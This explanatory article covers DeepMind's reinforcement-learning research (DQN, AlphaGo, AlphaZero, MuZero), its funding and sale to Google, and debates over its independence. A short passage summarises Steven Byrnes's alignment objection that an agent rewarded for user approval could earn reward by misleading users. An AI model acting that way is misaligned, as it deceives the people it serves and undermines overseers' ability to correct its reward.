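# DeepMind's reinforcement-learning research and its ownership by Google

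## DeepMind's founding plan, reinforcement learning and the sale to Google

DeepMind is an artificial-intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in November 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. Its stated goal from the start was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Its main method was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error, with rewards for good outcomes, instead of by copying examples. For its first nine years under Google, DeepMind sold nothing to the public, while its owner made most of its money from advertising. The founders spent much of that time trying to win more independence from Google. In April 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its own AI research team in California, to form Google DeepMind,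 which now builds Google's Gemini family of chatbot models.

Hassabis had been one of England's best young chess players and, as a teenager, had helped design a hit video game, *Theme Park*. He later earned a degree in computer science and a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg, a New Zealander, had written a doctoral thesis titled *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) and had helped bring the term "artificial general intelligence" into use. Hassabis and Legg met in 2009 at University College London. Suleyman, the third founder, had worked in charity and policy.

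### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting on an environment, such as a video game. At each step, the agent receives an observation (the picture on the screen) and picks an action from a fixed list (left, right, fire). The environment then returns a new picture and a number called the reward, which in a video game is the change in the score. The DeepMind researcher David Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described this as learning "solely from rewards or punishments". Nobody tells the agent which action was right. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that made DeepMind well known, point out that feedback on an action may arrive only after many thousands of steps.

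The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over the rest of the game, with later rewards counting for less. Researchers call this quantity the discounted return:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + γ³·rₜ₊₃ + … (up to the end of the game)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues set γ at 0.99 in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the fuller account that *Nature* published in February 2015. This discounts a reward by only 1% per step, but the discount compounds quickly. Their program chose an action about 15 times a second, so a point 100 steps away, or roughly seven seconds, counts for 37% of a point now. A point 1,000 steps away, a little over a minute, counts for about 0.004%.

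Q-learning, the method DeepMind used, gives every pair of situation s and action a a value, Q(s, a). This is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. With correct Q values the agent needs no further plan: it takes the action with the highest one. To find them, the program uses a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. The value of an action must equal the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Where the two sides disagree, the program shifts its estimate part of the way towards the second:

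Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this line s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α (alpha) is the learning rate, which fixes the size of the shift. Take Pong, the bat-and-ball game, with the ball on its way to the agent's paddle. Suppose the current estimate for "up" is 0.70, the move brings no point, the best action in the next picture has an estimated value of 0.80, and α is 0.1. The new estimate is:

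0.70 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 0.80 − 0.70) = 0.709

The estimate rises slightly because the next position turned out better than the old figure implied. If the move had lost the point (a reward of −1) and the best next value were 0, the same line would give 0.70 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.70) = 0.53. Over many games, these updates spread the value of winning or losing a point back to the moves that led to it. In DeepMind's trained Pong player, all the moves had values near 0.7 while the ball was some way off. Once the ball was close, the value of "down" fell to −0.9, since moving down meant missing the ball.

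The program also needed to explore, because an agent that always took its highest-valued action would never test the others. DeepMind had it start with entirely random moves, reduced the random share to 10% over the first million frames, and kept that share for the rest of training.

### Why a general learner, and why games

The founders' case for this route to AGI started from a 2007 paper in which Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up the average reward an agent would collect in every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. By that definition, a generally intelligent agent is good at collecting reward in many environments, and RL is the part of AI that studies reward-seeking agents. Mnih and colleagues cite the definition in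 *Nature* when they call a single algorithm for many tasks "a central goal of general artificial intelligence".

A second argument came from neuroscience. People and animals manage many tasks with one brain, and the signals of their dopamine neurons resemble the error term in RL algorithms, the bracket in the line above. A machine that learned in a similar way might therefore also learn many kinds of task. RL lacked perception, a way to turn raw images into useful concepts, and after 2006 deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) began to provide it. In an interview in St. Cloud State University's *The Deep Mind of Dennis Hassabis* (2015), Hassabis called RL "equally important" to deep learning. Silver summarised the programme as "AI = RL + DL" in *Tutorial*, his slides for a machine-learning conference. The Times Magazine quoted the company's mission as "To solve intelligence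 and then to use that to solve everything else."

Most of these statements date from after the sale and make the plan look tidier than it may have been in 2010. Legg and Hutter's definition covers any agent that collects reward, however it was built, so it gives no reason to think that trial and error from a blank start is a practical way to build one. RL's practical record in 2010 was also poor. Its great success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s that reached a superhuman level by playing against copies of itself. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers did worse, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice lead a program into new positions. Theorists had also shown that Q-learning with a neural network can diverge, with its estimates growing without limit. Much of the field had gone back to simpler models and hand-designed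 features.

Games were a sensible place to test the bet. A game comes with a score, so the researchers did not have to invent a reward. Other people had designed Atari's games to be hard for humans, which made it difficult to rig the test in the program's favour, and the games differ a good deal from one another. An emulator, software that imitates the old console, can run millions of frames with little computing power. People can also play the same games, so the program's scores can be compared with theirs.

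### The Atari system

DeepMind's program, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), combined Q-learning with a deep neural network. No table could hold a Q value for every possible screen, so the network took the screen as input and estimated a value for each joystick action. Training adjusted the network's weights to move each estimate towards its target, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The input was the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving, and each frame was shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. DeepMind did not give the program the rules of the game, a list of objects or any information about what each button did.

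During training, every increase in the score counted as a reward of +1 and every decrease as −1, whatever its size. This let the algorithm use the same settings for every game, but the program could not distinguish large gains from small ones.

The main technical contribution was making the training stable. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and the agent's current strategy determines what it experiences next, so a program that learns only from the latest frames can get stuck with a poor strategy. If it currently rates "left" as the best move, for example, it soon has data about little else. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the last million steps and trained on random samples from them, a technique called "experience replay". In the 2015 version they calculated the training targets with a second copy of the network that was updated only periodically, because with a single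 network, raising one estimate tends to raise its own target too. In Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, an explanation for general readers, DeepMind's researchers reported that performance fell severely when they switched experience replay off. They acknowledged in 2013 that they had no proof that the method converges, though it did not diverge in any of their experiments.

The table gives the average scores from the 2013 paper, which covered seven games. The last column converts these scores using the formula DeepMind adopted in 2015, which sets random play at 0% and the human player at 100%.

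| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert | DQN as % of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6 |

DQN beat the human expert on three games. Mnih and colleagues described its Beam Rider performance as close to human, though its score was only about halfway between random play and the expert's. It was far behind on the other three games, which they attributed to the need for strategies that extend over long periods. They also claimed to outperform all previous methods on six of the seven games. The exception was Space Invaders, where an evolutionary method with a hand-built object detector had a higher best single game, 1,720 points against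 DQN's 1,075. On average scores, DQN beat the earlier RL methods on all seven games.

Two years later the *Nature* paper extended the test to 49 games. DQN outscored the best earlier RL methods on 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29. The title's "human-level" refers to that 75% threshold, which DQN missed on the other 20 games. In Breakout it learned a strategy that good players use, digging a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces along the top and clears bricks by itself. It did poorly at Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which rewards are rare. Mnih and colleagues attributed this to the need for long-range planning. DQN's discounting of future rewards probably also hurt, since it nearly erased the value of a reward one minute away.

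The result was limited as evidence of progress toward AGI. The human tester practised each game for about two hours, while DQN played each for about 38 days, some 450 times as long, so the comparison measured final skill and revealed little about how fast the program learned. DeepMind also trained a new network for every game. The same algorithm and settings worked across boxing, driving and shooting games, but a network that could play Pong had no skill at Breakout. Even with these limits, it was an advance on a problem that much of the field had given up on. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, ranks the step from raw pixels to actions as a major achievement, and dates success across the full set of 57 Atari games to 2020. By then DeepMind had also applied deep networks and trial-and-error learning to Go, with AlphaGo.

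### Money before the sale

None of this brought in revenue. DeepMind had a ten-year plan for an agent with the thinking power of a rodent, and it asked prospective employees whether they wanted to "build brains". Hassabis later recalled that when investors asked "What's your product?", he answered "The most important thing of all time."

The fullest account of these years is *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for over thirty hours and also used Suleyman, by then estranged from Hassabis, as a source, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Infinity Machine* (2026) page. This access was unusually good, but much of the story relies on Hassabis's memory. Some details below come second-hand from 虎嗅's *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site by someone who works at a Chinese AI laboratory and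 read the biography.

DeepMind's first large investment came from Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley venture capitalist. Hassabis and Legg met him at a conference in 2010. To get a second meeting, Hassabis talked about the balance between bishop and knight in chess instead of pitching the company. In early 2011 Thiel's firm invested more than $2 million. According to the Chinese essay, it paid $2.3 million for close to half of the company, which, if right, was a large stake to give up for that sum. Elon Musk invested about $8 million in 2013 ($5 million according to the essay) and has said he did so to keep an eye on progress in AI. 虎嗅 also describes a $25 million round that year, of which $13.6 million came from Solina Chau on behalf of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. It is unclear whether Musk's money was part of that round, so the figures can't be reliably totalled.

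These sums were small compared with what Google could spend. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two students auctioned their tiny company. DeepMind bid $10 million, according to the same essay, and Google won with $44 million, more than DeepMind raised in its whole 2013 round.

### The sale and its terms

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, The Spectator's review of Mallaby's biography, describes competing bids from Musk, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. A *Book review* on the forum LessWrong adds that Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down for failing to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk may have prompted Google's interest by boasting to Page about the investment in DeepMind. It is less clear why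 DeepMind's founders rejected Musk's bid, since Mallaby says little about it and other accounts conflict.

Google has never disclosed the price. The best available estimate is the usual figure of $650 million, which several people with knowledge of the deal have given to reporters and The Spectator's reviewer repeats. 新智元's *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026), a Chinese technology report, puts the price at $400 million to $500 million, and press reports since 2014 have ranged from $400 million to $650 million. Some of this variation may come from confusion over currency, since a British headline at the time reported £400 million, then about $660 million. The $650 million figure also fits what Hassabis received. A 2014 regulatory filing shows his stake as 21%, and 21% of $650 million is $136.5 million, almost exactly the $136 million that The Spectator reports. However, someone may have calculated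 that payout from the price, in which case it isn't independent evidence.

Hassabis and his partners feared for their independence, but they sold to Google, the lower bidder, because they reasoned that its money would keep DeepMind alive and give them time and resources for science. Hassabis was also tired of having to prove the company's worth in every funding round, and he thought Google took AI more seriously than the other technology giants did. Another reason to sell to Google was the need for computing power. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, the interviewer observes that only a few giants have the computing power that AGI will need, which gives Google more leverage over Hassabis "than he might like to admit". Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) argues, more favourably, that Google's cash freed DeepMind's scientists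 to do open-ended research without worrying much about revenue.

The founders asked for conditions, and Google accepted them. Neither company has published the agreement, so its contents rest on what people have said since:

1. DeepMind would stay in London and run its own affairs. In a 2024 documentary Hassabis described the arrangement as "run independently, in London".
2. It would do pure research and not deal with products.
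3. Google would set up a board to oversee the ethics and safety of the technology. Google and DeepMind later declined to reveal who sat on it.
4. Google would not use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. TIME reports this as a pledge that Hassabis extracted when he joined. 新智元 extends the ban to surveillance, and that part has thinner support.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the founders kept a means of enforcing the terms, such as a block of voting shares or a right to buy the company back. According to TIME, the weapons pledge no longer stands.

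### Google's business and the creation of Alphabet

Advertising made up about nine-tenths of Google's revenue in 2014, with the rest coming from sources such as app sales, hardware and a cloud business that rents out computing power. Companies bid in automatic auctions to advertise beside search results, and usually pay when a user clicks. Google also sells advertising on YouTube and on other firms' websites. A research laboratory could help Google by improving its products or cutting its costs, but it had no direct way to earn money. In 2015 a new holding company, Alphabet, run by Page, took ownership of Google and of a set of semi-independent companies that it called its "bets". Google kept search, advertising, YouTube, Android and cloud under a new chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The bets had their own chiefs, and Alphabet began to report their losses separately from Google's profits,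 so investors could see what the long-term projects cost. Google's self-driving car project soon became one of the bets, under the name Waymo. Hassabis wanted the same standing for DeepMind, but unlike Waymo, DeepMind had Google as its only customer.

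## Five views of DeepMind inside Google

Hassabis's request that DeepMind have the same standing as Waymo started an argument that has lasted more than a decade. Participants disagree about what DeepMind was for and who should own it, and Hassabis has argued on both sides.

### The founders, 2015 to 2019

In these years DeepMind's founders believed that a laboratory that might build AGI should not answer to shareholders alone. AGI would affect people everywhere, most of whom own no Alphabet stock, and it could give great power to whoever controlled it. Alphabet's directors owe legal duties to the company and its stockholders, and they can consider other people's interests mainly where this also serves the business. People who know Hassabis have told reporters that he thought only a DeepMind detached from Google's profit motive could ensure responsible development.

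The case was strongest on timing. Commercial pressure on a laboratory rises as its technology starts to work, because there is more money to be made and rivals are close behind. Binding rules are therefore best agreed early, while AGI still looks remote and the owner gives up little by accepting them. The terms of the 2014 sale were a weak substitute because they depended on the goodwill of particular people, above all Larry Page. One chief executive's promise does not bind the next, and Pichai, in Mallaby's account, had a nearer-term view of AI than Page did.

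The founders' proposals included a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents, with the independents deciding when the other two groups disagreed. They also proposed making DeepMind a "global interest company", with no shareholders and a charter that bound it to the public interest. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion towards a separation, according to Axios.

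The case lacked a good account of who would control the founders. Some outsiders feared Hassabis more than they feared Google. Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders in 2016 that DeepMind wanted "one mind to rule the world". Mallaby, who admires Hassabis, told Axios that the classic criticism is of a "messianic" wish to be the person who brings AI to the world. If DeepMind had left Alphabet with its founders still in charge, power would have been just as concentrated, but in different hands. Much would have depended on who the three independents were and who could replace them.

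### Hassabis after the talks

Hassabis has since come to a different view, which Mallaby largely shares. Nobody in 2016 knew what AGI would look like, what dangers it would bring or what a safe release would involve, so nobody could write a charter that settled the hard cases in advance. When an unforeseen case arises, the people making the decision have to interpret the rules. They will do that well only if they trust one another, and if they do, they can manage without most of the rules.

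Boards also tend to give way when the pressure is greatest. The usual example is OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Outside board members also have interests of their own, as Hassabis had learned earlier. In 2015 DeepMind held a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and invited Musk and Hoffman. By the end of the year both were backing OpenAI, and according to Mallaby, Hassabis felt double-crossed. He nevertheless later accepted Hoffman's pledge.

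On this view, influence comes from being present when Google makes its decisions. The head of all of Google's AI work can delay a launch or change a policy, while the head of a separate institute can only advise. Staying at Google also solves the problem of funding. Axios reports that Hassabis, asked at Davos about pressure to earn money through advertising, replied that the company felt no need for "knee-jerk decisions". OpenAI was then testing advertisements and projecting a loss of $14 billion for 2026. Mallaby adds that Google and Hassabis together responded to ChatGPT far better than people expected, and that Gemini set off a "code red" at OpenAI in late 2025.

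The premise about rules is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Economists call an agreement that cannot cover every case an incomplete contract. Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work showing the importance of who has the right to decide the cases such a contract doesn't cover. Inside Google, Alphabet has that right. So if good rules can't be written in advance, it matters more who sits on the board. Trust has a mixed record too, since the weapons pledge that Hassabis won in 2014 lapsed while he had a say in Google's decisions. A rich parent company doesn't remove all pressure either. Five months after ChatGPT appeared, Hassabis told Mallaby that this was "wartime". The view is also convenient for someone who failed to get the board and was then promoted, although that does not make it wrong.

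### Google's managers and investors

Google's managers thought AI was too important to give up control of. Search uses it to rank pages, the advertising business uses it to predict clicks, and the cloud business sells it to other companies. If an outside board had run the laboratory, people with no stake in those businesses could have decided which inventions Google could use. Ruth Porat, then Alphabet's finance chief, was one of the executives who opposed a separation on these grounds, according to people who described the discussions to reporters.

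The comparison with Waymo did not persuade them either. A separate DeepMind with Google as its only customer would still have depended on Google for money, and Google would have lost the right to direct its work.

Managers also had a painful example of research that earned money for someone else. In 2017 researchers at Google Brain published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and Google let anyone use it. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which came out before Google's own chatbot. Some investors have blamed this on a wider habit of putting science first. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management, which sold about $14 million of Alphabet shares in 2025, compared the company to a team that has all the talent and still fails to win the championship. Former employees say a DeepMind project to apply AI to financial trading, which had more than 20 researchers and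 engineers, faded because Hassabis's attention was elsewhere.

This is a good argument for owning a laboratory but a weaker one for steering its research towards products. The Transformer came from Google Brain, which was already part of Google and close to its products, yet Google was still slow to release a chatbot. Something other than DeepMind's distance from Google's products must explain that delay. Not all of Google's management shares the investors' complaint. James Manyika, a senior vice president, has defended Hassabis's habit of picking the most ambitious version of every problem. Alphabet's share price also reached a record in November 2025, the month Munster's criticism appeared.

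### Silver, Sutton and learning from experience

David Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who taught Silver at the University of Alberta, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They care less about who owns DeepMind than about what it works on. They think intelligence comes from learning by experience, and that the field is neglecting the main problem by concentrating on imitating human text.

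Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argued in *Reward is enough* that the pursuit of reward could be enough to produce every ability we associate with intelligence. Their example is a squirrel whose only goal is to be less hungry. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the place, and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. This simple goal calls for perception, planning, memory and social skill because the squirrel's world is complicated. The choice of goal may hardly matter. An agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects might first learn to find beaches, and a very capable one might later invent quarrying tools or found a company that collects pebbles.

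Sutton had earlier proposed the "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal can be expressed as a reward to maximise. Silver and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2021. They expect a simple reward to produce abilities that it does not directly target, as long as the environment is rich enough. A designer can instead produce almost any single ability by rewarding it directly, for example with a point for each object the program names correctly. A McGill University lecturer, in slides titled *Reward is Enough*, suggested that "Interaction + Goals are enough" would be a better name.

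Silver and colleagues' main evidence was AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that alone it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier Go researchers had treated as separate problems. Silver and colleagues also conjectured that a powerful enough trial-and-error learner in a rich environment would become generally intelligent, but they gave no guarantee about how much experience it would need.

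The main published objection is to the idea that one number can stand for everything an agent should care about. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accepted that a single reward could account for learning and imitation, but not for behaviour that balances conflicting aims. The usual way to combine aims is a weighted sum, and weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose a delivery robot can work in three ways, which score as follows:

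| Way of working | Speed | Safety | Total, if speed has weight w and safety 1 − w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Timid | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The larger of 10w and 10(1 − w) is at least 5 for any w, so the robot never picks the balanced way, even if its owner would much prefer it. Vamplew and colleagues added that an agent that sees only the total cannot adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change, while one that tracks speed and safety separately can. They pointed to animals, which must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days. They also thought that giving a very capable system a single reward carried an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

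A single number need not be a weighted sum, which partly solves the problem with weighted sums. If the robot's reward is the lower of its two scores, the balanced way wins by 4 to 0. Strict priorities are harder to handle. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that a reward can express an agent's goals only if the agent's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, plus a condition on how it compares earlier and later outcomes. An owner who would accept no loss of safety, however small, for any gain in speed breaks one of the standard axioms. Other critics reject the framework altogether. Vacslav Glukhov argued in *Reward is not enough* (2022) that reward maximisation fails to explain observed intelligent behaviour and is of little help in building safe machines. The complaint about the single number recurs in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026),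 so the dispute is still open.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) divide the field's recent history into an era of simulation, when programs mastered games, and an era of human data, when language models learned from text. They acknowledge that one language model can write poetry and diagnose illnesses, while each game-playing agent could do only one narrow thing, and they say this is why most researchers dropped learning from experience. In their view, agents then lost the ability to discover things that people do not know. A program trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain physics through spirits, and only contact with the world could correct it.

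Silver and Sutton propose bringing back experience on a larger scale. An agent would learn continuously over months or years, whereas a chatbot starts afresh with each conversation. The agent's rewards would come from the consequences of its actions. Today an expert typically judges whether a health assistant's advice looks good, so the assistant cannot discover anything better than the expert can recognize. Silver and Sutton would instead reward it for changes in the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. They also answer part of Vamplew and colleagues' objection. The reward would still be a single number, but a neural network would combine these signals according to what the user wants and adjust the mix as the user reacts.

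Their best evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, with software checking each step. In 2024 it reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. But mathematics suits this method unusually well, because a computer can check a proof in moments. A new drug takes years of trials, as Silver and Sutton themselves note, so gathering that kind of experience will always be slow and expensive.

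In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton why researchers shouldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience, since language models trained this way had won gold at the Olympiad. Sutton replied that proving theorems resembles planning, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world from what happens in it. He said a language model has no goal and makes no predictions about the world that events could prove wrong. Researchers could in principle begin with human knowledge, he said, but in practice those who did became attached to it and lost to methods that scale better. Patel also raised Arctic seal hunting, a skill too intricate for any one person to work out, which people learn by copying their elders. Sutton accepted the example but thought imitation was a thin layer on top of trial and error.

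In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was hardly a dead end for civilisation. Patel expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors of the kind Sutton favours. Sutton's position has softened a little. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about a company the two have founded, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the principle that methods which scale with computing power win, because they could absorb the whole internet but the internet is finite. Sutton reckons language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

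Steven Byrnes raises a different objection, about safety. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he agrees that the most powerful future systems will be RL agents but strongly disputes that anyone knows how to make them obey people or care about them. Silver and Sutton argue that designers can correct a bad reward step by step as people show concern, though they admit there is no guarantee. This kind of correction depends on honest signals, but an agent rewarded for its user's approval can also earn that reward by misleading the user.

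This argument is not a complaint about Google itself. In their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton attributed the move to language models to the breadth of what those models could do, and Sutton told Patel that the field follows "bandwagons and fashions". The charge that a commercial race drew DeepMind away from its main problem is a natural inference from their argument. Silver has since left to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

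### Critics of the programme itself

Other critics thought DeepMind's bet on RL was a mistake, regardless of who funded it. One person who had done business with Hassabis told reporters that DeepMind had produced "exquisite toys" and that mastering Go might mean a lot or nothing.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, gave the best-known technical version of this view in a talk at the NIPS machine-learning conference in December 2016. If intelligence is a cake, LeCun said, unsupervised learning (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts, without labels) is the bulk of the cake. Supervised learning, from examples people have labelled, is the icing, and RL is the cherry on top. He based the comparison on how much feedback each method gives a program. Predicting the next frames of a video gives it millions of bits per sample, and a label gives it between ten and ten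 thousand. A reward gives it a few bits, and only once in a while.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program that learned Go without human games, shows the scale of the problem. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Each result, a win or a loss, carries at most one bit, so the results of all those games total about 0.6 megabytes, less than a typical photograph. A program that gets so little information from each attempt needs an enormous number of attempts. That is practical in a game, where a computer can play thousands of rounds at once, but much less so for a robot or a medical treatment.

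Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, extended the argument to DeepMind's finances in an August 2019 *Wired* article, "DeepMind's Losses and the Future of Artificial Intelligence". DeepMind had just reported a loss of $572 million for 2018. Marcus thought Alphabet could afford this and worried more that DeepMind was relying mostly on one technique, deep RL, which he called "a kind of turbocharged memorization". He noted that a program that had mastered Breakout played badly once researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, and that DeepMind's StarCraft program of early 2019 had trained on one map and with one of the game's three races.

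Silver and colleagues replied in 2021 to the point about information. They wrote that an agent need not learn from the reward alone, because it can also learn to predict what it will see next and watch what other agents do. The reply is fair, but in making it they conceded much of LeCun's case, since he had called prediction the bulk of the cake. They had no proof that an agent could learn this way from a reasonable amount of experience, and said they preferred to take on the problem directly.

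After 2024 both sides could claim some success. In September of that year OpenAI released o1, a language model that it had trained by RL to reason at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025. The training began with a great deal of prediction and added rewards afterwards, as LeCun's cake analogy implies. But RL turned out to matter far more than the size of the cherry suggested, taking language models from unreliable arithmetic to gold medals in mathematics. The two stages work well together because, as Patel put it to Sutton, a model that has read a vast amount of text gets some hard problems right by itself, so it has successes for the reward to reinforce. The Atari program that failed at Montezuma's Revenge started from random moves and almost never received a reward.

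Marcus was right about the game-playing systems. Silver and Sutton now say much the same, that such agents never moved from closed problems with a clear score to open-ended ones. The generality Marcus found missing came from human text, which DeepMind's programme had set out to do without. But he was too pessimistic about RL itself. AlphaProof also combines a neural network with a strict logical checker, which is close to the hybrid of learning and symbolic reasoning he has long recommended.

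Hassabis has never accepted the description of games as "toys". In an interview published in June by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), he called them the "perfect proving ground" for testing ideas about algorithms. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that brought him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, is the strongest evidence that the laboratory could do more than win games. But it is weak evidence for RL, because AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already worked out.

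### The questions in dispute

Much of this disagreement comes down to matters of fact:

1. Did the research need Google's money and computers? Hassabis now thinks that a rich parent was worth the loss of control. The founders, with Hoffman's pledge, once thought they could pay their way outside.
2. What did Google's businesses get from DeepMind? The investors' complaint holds only if the return was small for the money spent.
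3. Why did the attempt to separate fail, and was Google ever willing to let DeepMind go?
4. Would an independent board have held out against money and rivals? The founders' plan relied on it, and Hassabis now doubts it.
5. Why was DeepMind late to language models? Managers can blame its distance from products, and LeCun's argument points to the bet on RL.
6. What happened to RL research after the merger of 2023? The race to ship Gemini may have starved it, or may have given it its most useful application so far.
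7. When did control pass from London to California, and how much of it did Hassabis keep?

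## Did the research need Google's money and computers?

DeepMind's Atari program of 2013 did not need Google's money or computers. It learned each game in a week or two on a single graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed for video games that also suits neural networks. The work that made the laboratory famous after the sale needed far more computing, because it relied on self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. DeepMind ran much of it on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that Google had designed for neural networks and at first kept for itself. Google also paid for a staff that came to cost hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and that funding would have been harder to replace than the chips.

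### Why self-play uses so much computing

A program that learns by self-play has to generate all its own examples instead of using games people have already played. It learns little from badly played games, so DeepMind's programs searched ahead before each move to play better, and this search took up most of the computing.

AlphaGo, the earliest of these programs, avoided much of the cost by learning first from human games. DeepMind trained a neural network on 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs until it could often predict the next move. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and a second network learned from such games to estimate which side was winning. In a match, AlphaGo combined the two networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which follows possible lines of play many moves deep and spends most of its time on the promising ones. Training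 the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, took 50 GPUs about four weeks, according to DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature*, and a start-up could have paid for that much computing.

AlphaGo Zero, its successor, did without the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A single network takes the board as its input. Its output is a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.
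2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulated lines of play, and nearly every simulation requires the network to evaluate a new position. The program then favours the moves that the search visited most often.
3. When the game ends, the program stores each position with the search's preferences and the result.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the search's preferences and to the actual winner. The improved network guides the searches in the next round of games.

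The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, which gives the network a stronger player to copy. DeepMind's best AlphaGo Zero network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, slightly below the program that had beaten Fan. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

But each training example then takes about 1,600 runs of the network, while a human game record needs none. At around 200 moves a game, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games required about 1.6 trillion runs. The learning in step 4 needed only 64 GPUs. DeepMind also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted experts' moves more accurately than the self-taught one, but the self-taught player beat it within a day of starting from random moves.

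Three later programs extended the method. AlphaZero applied it to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, starting from little more than the rules. MuZero also had to learn how each game worked. Earlier programs used the rules to search through what could follow from a move, while MuZero learned to predict the rewards, the likely winner and the best replies. AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which players act in real time and see only part of the map. Random moves would almost never win, so DeepMind first trained AlphaStar on 971,000 recorded human games. It then trained 12 agents together in a "league", using some of them to find the others' weaknesses.

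| Program | Result | Chips, as DeepMind reported them |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 | 50 GPUs to train the 2015 version; 48 TPUs to play Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Beat the version that had played Lee 100–0 | 64 GPUs for learning; no figure for self-play |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Beat the leading programs in chess, shogi and Go | 64 TPUs for learning; 5,000 for self-play |
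| MuZero (2019) | Matched AlphaZero at board games; set a record across 57 Atari games | Board games: 16 TPUs for learning, 1,000 for self-play. Atari: 8 and 32 |
| AlphaStar (2019) | Ranked above 99.8% of active human players | 32 TPUs for each agent, for 44 days |

MuZero needed more computing power when it searched more. It ran 800 simulations per move in board games but only 50 in Atari games, where it needed about a thirtieth as many chips for self-play.

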